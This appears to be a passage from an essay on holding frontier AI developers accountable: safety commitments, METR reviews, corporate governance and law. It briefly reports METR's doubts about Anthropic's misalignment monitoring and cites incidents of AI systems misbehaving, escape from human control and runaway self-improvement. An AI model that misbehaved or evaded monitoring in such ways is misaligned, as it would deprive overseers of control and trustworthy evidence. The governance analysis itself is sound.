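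Suppose a rival privately estimates that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, while OpenAI puts the rival's chance at 40%. By the rival's estimate, OpenAI should close its competing projects and offer help, but by its own estimate OpenAI owes the rival nothing. Nobody outside the two companies would know that the question had come up, and the Charter doesn't appoint anyone to settle it.

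Altman left the promise out of his April 2026 principles without explaining why, though the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website. He explained revisions to the principles only in general terms, saying that OpenAI must update its positions as it learns and is "a much larger force in the world" than it was. In place of the promise, he forecasts periods of cooperation with governments and rivals, which does not oblige OpenAI to do anything. A defender could argue that such cooperation suits a field with several strong competitors better than one company dropping its own effort to join another's.

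### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Under it, the company would not train or release a model beyond a given level of danger until it had the matching safeguards. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Williams and Freund likewise describe the old policy as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

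The rule led Anthropic to build classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, so that it could meet the third level, which deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic put that level into force in May 2025. In the same month, it narrowed the level's security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. It said that theft by the few employees capable of it did not significantly affect the risks in question.

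In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. The company's new Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that are "not hard commitments", and the company will publicly grade its progress toward them.

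Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, the highest levels might require protection that no company could achieve alone, such as security against the most capable intelligence services. Anthropic said it could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought that would betray the policy's purpose. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

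The argument that a company pausing alone only leaves the frontier to less careful rivals is serious, but it was as true in 2023. By its own account, Anthropic already expected then that the later safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped governments would have joined in by the time it needed them. It still made the promise, as its current policy acknowledges, "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

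The timing also invites suspicion. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. The new policy was in force two weeks later. One would expect this of a company escaping a rule that was about to bind it, and Anthropic openly said that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching levels at which it might be unable to comply.

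Later revisions both strengthened and weakened the provisions for outside review. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research again. The threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other things slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace is not a sign of it. But the revision also made outside review less likely to be required, because unless the Trust requests one, the policy requires it only for heavily redacted reports on models past this threshold. However, Anthropic began inviting reviewers before its policy required it to.

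Amodei defended this record in October 2026 after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of Anthropic's retreats that included the abandoned promise to pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei considered the policy changes necessary for flexibility and replied with a list of steps that had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model, strict biological filters and support for state regulation. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Developers therefore do sometimes hold back, in some cases more than they had promised to. But this restraint depended on the judgement of whoever was in charge at the time, and commitments are supposed to reduce that dependence.

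### A broken promise and two scorecards

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new "superalignment" team would lead the work. The promise was unusually concrete because it specified a quantity and a period, but OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had, so outsiders could not calculate what the 20% amounted to.

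The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Soon afterwards, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised share of computing power. OpenAI said it closed the team to integrate the researchers more deeply into its other work. That could be a sensible way to organise safety research, but it does not explain the shortfall. The promise did not make anyone responsible for measuring how much computing power the team received, so the public learned of the shortfall because people left and talked.

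*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023, using a detailed rubric that gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The method can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that didn't disclose what it did, and companies have good reasons not to disclose security measures. The scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check the promises than that companies broke them.

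*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Few of the companies had specified a capability level at which they would pause development. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, so a young industry was bound to score poorly against them. The 52% is more useful because it measures how much companies could improve by adopting only what at least one rival already does.

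### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews are the best evidence so far of what happens when an outsider checks a safety claim. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR also ran a pilot assessment that winter inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

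Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version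 also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. This counts in the company's favour, because the review was unflattering.

METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Successful scaling would remove that reason, so each more capable model would need a new safety argument, and METR doubted that the other arguments were strong enough to replace this one.

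In November METR published two more assessments, with far greater access than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but because readers can't see the redacted evidence, they have to trust METR's judgement of it instead of Anthropic's.

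Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last objection seems the strongest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. On the other hand, METR has three times published conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic, which suggests that its staff are more independent than their social ties would imply. METR has not yet told a company that the risk was too high to continue, so nobody knows how a company would respond.

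OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. They can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, although they may say when OpenAI refuses. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and said it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

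### Whether the commitments refute the comparison

The commitments refute a crude version of the comparison, in which developers offer only a distant promise. Anthropic built its classifiers because a rule required it to. On New Year's Day it will be possible to ask whether six companies have hired their auditors, a kind of question that the philosophers of spirit Lyotard described never faced.

But the thresholds and tests concern danger, not the benefit promised in the mission. No framework specifies a result that would show AGI was failing to benefit humanity, or a date for checking. Anthropic comes closest by requiring itself to explain how benefits justify risks, but it sets no measure of benefit, and its own employees write the explanation. A developer could keep every promise in its framework while the benefits went to very few people.

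Even companies' claims about danger are hard to test. Cotra argues that they do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" safety while the science is so young. An auditor can more easily confirm that Anthropic published a report on time than that the report's conclusion was right.

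A safety commitment could most directly weaken a grand narrative's claim to authority in the present. If a failed test stopped a company from scaling, the company's right to scale would depend on something other than humanity's future. Anthropic's first policy came closest to this. Under its present policy, a rival's carelessness can be a reason to continue, much as believers in a grand narrative treat a setback as a reason to press on. The reasoning may still be correct, but it means the developer decides when the promised future outweighs the present danger.

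### Ceremony and aspiration

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a less flattering explanation for rules that seldom stop anything. In *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt policies and departments that outsiders regard as proper because this brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work. When the official structure interferes with daily business, organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Such organisations tend to avoid close inspection and rely on an assumption that everyone is acting in good faith.

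OpenAI's promise of computing power fits the decoupling account well. It won the company credit in 2023, nobody could inspect the allocation, and according to Fortune's sources the work went on without it. The classifier gap at Anthropic is more ambiguous. Practice differed from policy for eleven months, but by mistake, and Anthropic reported the problem itself. Decoupling also does not explain why the company would pay to build the safeguards or invite METR into its offices. In February 2026 Anthropic did almost the opposite of decoupling when it rewrote its policy to match what it was prepared to do. That was more honest than retaining a promise it did not expect to honour, though it left outsiders with less to demand of the company.

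Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended a gap between words and deeds in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article on corporate social responsibility. When managers announce ideals they do not yet live up to, they give employees and critics a standard to hold them to, and the talk can start to change what the organisation does. If people punish every shortfall as hypocrisy, companies will promise only what they already do.

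The case of the embedded evaluators supports them. Amodei promised employee-like access, Altman matched the promise on September 12, and two months later four organisations had agreements with OpenAI. Critics then judged those agreements against Altman's pledge, without which the programme might have looked generous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's statement.

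Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's new policy, makes a similar case from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks the old strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Such goals can be more ambitious because a company that misses one has not broken its word. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two goals on its roadmap, completing an internal report and launching ambitious research projects on security. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for them.

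Those are real steps, but launching a project is easier than succeeding at it, and a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it will reach. Christensen and his colleagues' argument also works only if the wording of the commitments doesn't change. Critics could hold Altman to a two-month-old pledge because everyone remembered it. It is much harder to hold OpenAI to the promise to stand aside, now that the company has two sets of principles and only one includes it. Even with a standard to cite, a critic can only embarrass the company, unless the critic is a regulator, a court or an employee it can't easily replace.

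### Programmes in Lyotard's own examples

The grand narratives in Lyotard's text had concrete programmes, contrary to another assumption behind the objection. He described how Humboldt had to choose between rival plans by Fichte and Schleiermacher when the University of Berlin was founded. The French story of emancipation came with a national school policy. Lyotard thought that in Marxism the party took over the university's role in the German story, and a party has members, congresses and instructions.

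Lyotard also thought that events could refute grand narratives, and in *The Postmodern Explained* he listed some that he believed had done so. In his view, the workers' uprisings against Communist governments in Budapest in 1956 and in Poland in 1980 refuted the doctrine that the party and the workers were one, and the crash of 1929 refuted the doctrine that free markets make everyone richer. A grand narrative in his sense could therefore have detailed plans and run into awkward facts and still be a grand narrative, with its adherents deciding whether those facts counted against it.

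The Soviet Union's first five-year plan, which is not one of Lyotard's examples, had more numbers and firmer dates than any AI safety framework. It began in 1928, and the leadership declared it complete after four years and three months. Judged by the five questions, the plan was clear about who had to do what by when. It failed on who checked, because the state collected the statistics and the party judged success. It also failed on consequences, because officials who missed their targets could suffer badly, but the party, whose authority was at issue, would keep the right to set the next plan whatever targets were missed.

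A developer leaves Lyotard's category only if somebody outside the company can find that it has failed, and that finding limits what the company may do next. Publishing thresholds and dates is not enough. METR's access partly meets the first condition, but none of the voluntary commitments yet meets the second.

This reply to the objection weakens Lyotard's side by widening the category, since almost any large institution has an ideal, a programme and some control over how people judge its results. Anthropic also differs from a ruling party in important ways, since its staff can quit, its critics can publish and its rivals would be glad to expose it. The comparison is best limited to particular decisions in which a developer appeals to humanity's future and also makes the final judgement on whether it has kept its promises.

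### What the commitments offer to people who bear local costs

None of the safety frameworks contains a commitment to a data centre's neighbours, or to the data workers and authors whose claims reached parliaments and courts. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the company's other concerns to other policies. This division is sensible, since rules on noise don't belong in a document about engineered pandemics, but it allows a developer to meet all its safety commitments without responding to anyone in Southaven. Anthropic also weighs its models' benefits against their harms "from the perspective of the world at large", which again sets the total for humanity against losses that fall on a few people.

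The outside evaluators don't provide local accountability. They answer to the public by publishing their work, but they study what models might do, and residents can't ask them to look at a turbine. Altman's principles mention "minimizing local harms", but he did not say which harms, how small they should be, who would measure them or what OpenAI would owe anyone harmed. The phrase is therefore an aspiration and not yet a published commitment.

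The settlement in Saline Township does better on the five questions than any of the safety frameworks. It binds Related Digital to a noise limit of 55 decibels, which anyone with a sound meter can check and a court can enforce. The township got these terms only because it had refused the project and the developer had sued. OpenAI could offer Pike County similar terms without a lawsuit by writing its promised community measures into a contract that sets the limits, lets the county choose who monitors them, and fixes a payment for each breach.

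## Who can enforce a mission or a commitment in law

Saline Township can sue Related Digital over a noise limit because the township is a party to the settlement. Nobody signed OpenAI's mission on humanity's behalf, so a court will enforce it only if the law gives somebody else the right to ask for enforcement. Donors, state officials, stockholders, trustees and regulators can each make demands of a frontier developer, but usually much narrower ones than benefit to humanity.

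### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission

Few private people could have had a better claim to enforce OpenAI's mission than Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it. He sued in August 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust, an arrangement in which people hold property that they may use only for a stated public purpose. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

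In an earlier ruling, reported by Local News Matters, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". But she limited the trial to Musk's legal claims. Besides the charitable claim, these accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and Microsoft of aiding the breach. ABC News reported that she warned the lawyers, particularly Musk's, not to go into broader concerns about AI. Both sides said they wanted AGI to benefit humanity, but the jury did not have to decide whether it would benefit or harm anyone.

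The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission either. In May 2026, after three weeks of evidence in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so it could not cover anything before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its cap on profits.

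The jury's verdict was advisory and did not bind the judge, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer called the outcome "substantive" because, in his view, it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Molo said there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and planned to appeal. Both descriptions can be right. The jury reached a conclusion only about the timing of Musk's claims, and no court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

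A three-year limit suits a donor who finds that a charity has sold its building, but the promised benefit of AGI may be decades away, and a donor who waits to see whether it arrives will be too late to sue. People who gave OpenAI nothing are in an even weaker position. Courts seldom let members of the public sue a charity merely because they are among the many people it is supposed to help.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

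American law mostly leaves enforcing a nonprofit's mission or commitments to state attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general is elected by a state of about a million people and represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so the attorney general has legal standing to act for 8 billion people.

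That official, Kathy Jennings, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, used their position when OpenAI wanted to restructure. The company first proposed that its nonprofit should stop overseeing the business. After both offices pressed it, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. In October 2025 the two states agreed not to object, on conditions that include these:

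- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission.
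- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a loss of its power over the board or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It is the strongest legal means that anyone outside a frontier developer has of enforcing the developer's mission.

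OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stand aside for a safer project. Altman left this promise out of his 2026 principles, but OpenAI told both states that it would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. This may be why OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website. The promise is still loosely worded, but two attorneys general now have grounds to ask OpenAI what it thinks the promise means.

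The agreement has gaps. California receives notice of a change to the mission but has no express veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to rely on general charity law. The Foundation's control depends on a special class of stock, which its own board may decide to give up. OpenAI must report progress toward its mission, but nobody has specified what would count as progress.

The people who can say no to the company may also be reluctant to do so. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, said that with so much money at stake "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he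 saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

The states anticipated part of this problem. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and Delaware required a second director to be independent of that board within a year. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and only observes the company's meetings, which appears to meet the deadline. But Altman, or someone he designates, still ordinarily decides whether to release a model. The committee can intervene, but there is no public record of it stopping a release.

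Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the terms of the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The attorneys general would then have to weigh humanity's interest against that of a large local employer. California's agreement already combines these interests. Bonta entered into it on behalf of "the People of the State of California", and its opening pages record OpenAI's contribution to the state's jobs and tax revenue. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is the only place whose interests the agreement protects by name.

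### What stockholders can demand

Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto was not legally binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by becoming public benefit corporations, which makes each company's mission part of its legal purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the legal consequences.

As written, the duty to balance requires directors to weigh profit against the interests of everyone the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A family that breathes exhaust from a company's turbines is materially affected, so the board must consider that family's interests.

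But under the statute, directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in how the company behaves. The board must weigh the family's interests, but the family cannot sue if the board weighs them badly. Only stockholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

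Listing makes that test much easier to meet at a company as large as Anthropic. At a value of $1 trillion, 2% of the shares would cost $20 billion. Anthropic completed its share sale on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Since then, $2 million in shares has been enough for the right to sue, about one ten-thousandth of the cost of that 2% stake.

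A suit to enforce the duty to balance would be hard to win. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the company can usually protect the director from having to pay damages.

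Suppose a board approves gas turbines near a school after reading a consultant's report that puts the health cost at $30 million and the cost of delay at $200 million. If a stockholder sued because they thought the report undervalued the children's health, the board would almost certainly win, because it informed itself and reached a conclusion that some sensible people would share.

Delaware's reporting requirements for public benefit corporations are weaker than the name suggests. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit and for the people it affects, its standards for measuring progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company must publish the statement or have an outsider certify its performance only if its certificate of incorporation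 or bylaws require it. OpenAI's duty to report to the public every year comes from its agreement with California, not from Delaware's statute.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general negotiated terms for its mission. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic told investors that it had created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help it strike the balance that Delaware law requires. The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds one special share, which carries no right to profits but "generally" lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

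A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Buyers of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%. According to the prospectus, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it for a period of 90 days.

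The Trust's majority on the board is less secure than the number of seats suggests. Stokel-Walker writes that the Trust can appoint and remove four of seven directors. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a report for the Associated Press, Ortutay (2026) writes that the Trust elects three directors outright and the founders' votes decide another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control. If the other six directors split evenly on whether to release a model, the deciding vote goes to a director whom the Trust proposed and the founders' side accepted.

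Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power makes it a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The Trust was designed to keep the company independent of investors, but its power also lets a founder sit on the committee that vets the seventh director.

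Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thought the trustees looked like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organisation. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

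The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not legally accountable to humanity. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a negligent trustee. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust's governing agreement was not public in October 2026 and that the trustees elect their own successors.

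Even trustees determined to act would have limited powers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the Trust cannot make everyday decisions, and that if it disagrees with the directors, it has to go through the effort of removing them and may not be able to remove a majority. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

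The experts Ortutay consulted also thought Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, worried that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe they are working for humanity and might not ask the right questions about what benefit means. Independent trustees are a reasonable remedy for that problem only if they come from outside the same circle.

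### Directors who are free to refuse profit

All this discretion has a serious defence, which Gadinis illustrated with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had the discretion to consider who the buyer was.

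Ordinary company law restricts directors most when a company is being sold. In daily business, courts already allow them to give up some profit for a plausible long-term reason. Directors of a public benefit corporation keep this freedom even when somebody offers a fortune for control of a dangerous technology. The same rule protects a board that delays a lucrative model because its test results are ambiguous. A stockholder could sue, but would win only if no sensible person would have waited. These directors can act within days and without proof of harm, while a legislature may take years.

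Founders with a voting majority strengthen the protection, since investors cannot replace them after a bad quarter. But the founders also have a financial interest in the company. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares when Anthropic filed. That is roughly 1.4% of the company, calculated from Lichtenberg's figures, or about $14 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion. They have promised to give away 80%.

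Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that people with the power to override investors for the sake of a mission, whom they call "agents without principals", can do too much as well as too little. Their first example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and in 2022, contrary to what the directors wanted, it gave the Israeli firm everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently.

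The other example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Fried and Reiter think concern for the safety mission was at least part of the motive, whereas an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. In either case, the directors had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, because the staff and investors could take away what made the company valuable.

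Two failures are too few to reject the idea, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. Ben & Jerry's worked under this arrangement for about two decades before the dispute, and a board that had prepared its case better might have had a different result in 2023. Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's version safer for investors, because a large enough majority of them could dismiss the trustees under the terms in force before the share sale. But they concede that this power makes the trustees less able to protect the public. They also point out that one cautious company may achieve little if rivals take whatever it declines, which is Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

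Directors who may refuse profit are therefore a safeguard against investors. But they do not provide accountability to the people a decision affects, because the same law protects a board whether it withholds a model or releases it.

### Laws that turn safety frameworks into duties

Regulators can make demands of developers that never adopted a special legal form. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must not make materially false statements about whether they are following the framework, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, within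 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who disclose certain dangers.

A company that breaks its promise can therefore break the law, but the company still writes the promise. If it replaces a commitment to pause with a weaker one and explains why, California enforces the weaker one. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for a breach, up to $1 million for each violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer operations in training than the law's threshold of 10²⁶, which suggests that some powerful models could fall outside the law's definition, depending on how the state counts later rounds of training.

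The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can demonstrate compliance through a code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework, follow it and report to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3%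 would be about $2 billion.

Legislators set the Act's duties, so a company that weakened its framework would still have to show the Commission that it was managing the risk adequately.

The United States had no federal equivalent in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes nearest to giving an injured person a claim of their own, because it would make developers liable when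 unintended actions by their models harm third parties.

### Who acts for humanity and who acts for a place

Only Delaware's attorney general has a legal role in representing the "humanity" named in a developer's mission. The role exists because OpenAI began as a charity, so it does not extend to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. It is also an odd kind of representation because, in Grant and Keohane's terms, the attorney general answers to those who delegated the power, Delaware's voters. If former data workers in Nairobi thought that Jennings had neglected their share of humanity's interest, they could write to her office but not vote her out. European commissioners and California's attorney general likewise act for their own publics, and people elsewhere benefit when a safer model reaches them too.

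None of these enforcers acts on behalf of the places that bear the burdens of scaling. SB 53 covers disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only when a model contributes to them in certain ways, so exhaust from a power plant does not count. The European Act protects people in Europe from risks that models pose. OpenAI's agreement with California would let the state ask about moving the headquarters, but not about a lease in Ohio. Residents of Pike County or Southaven have to rely on permits, zoning and pollution law, as they would with any other industrial company nearby.

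Company law offers neighbours one way to sue, which is to become investors. Two thousand people living near an Anthropic data centre could each buy $1,000 of its shares and together reach the $2 million needed to sue over how its board had balanced competing interests. They would generally have to own the shares before the board made its decision. OpenAI was not listed in May, when the Daily Journal put its value at $800 billion. At that value, the roughly 27,000 residents of Pike County would need shares worth $16 billion to sue, or nearly $600,000 each. In either case, the neighbours would be suing as shareholders, even though they wanted to stop the company's noise, and a judge would ask whether any sensible person could have approved the board's decision.
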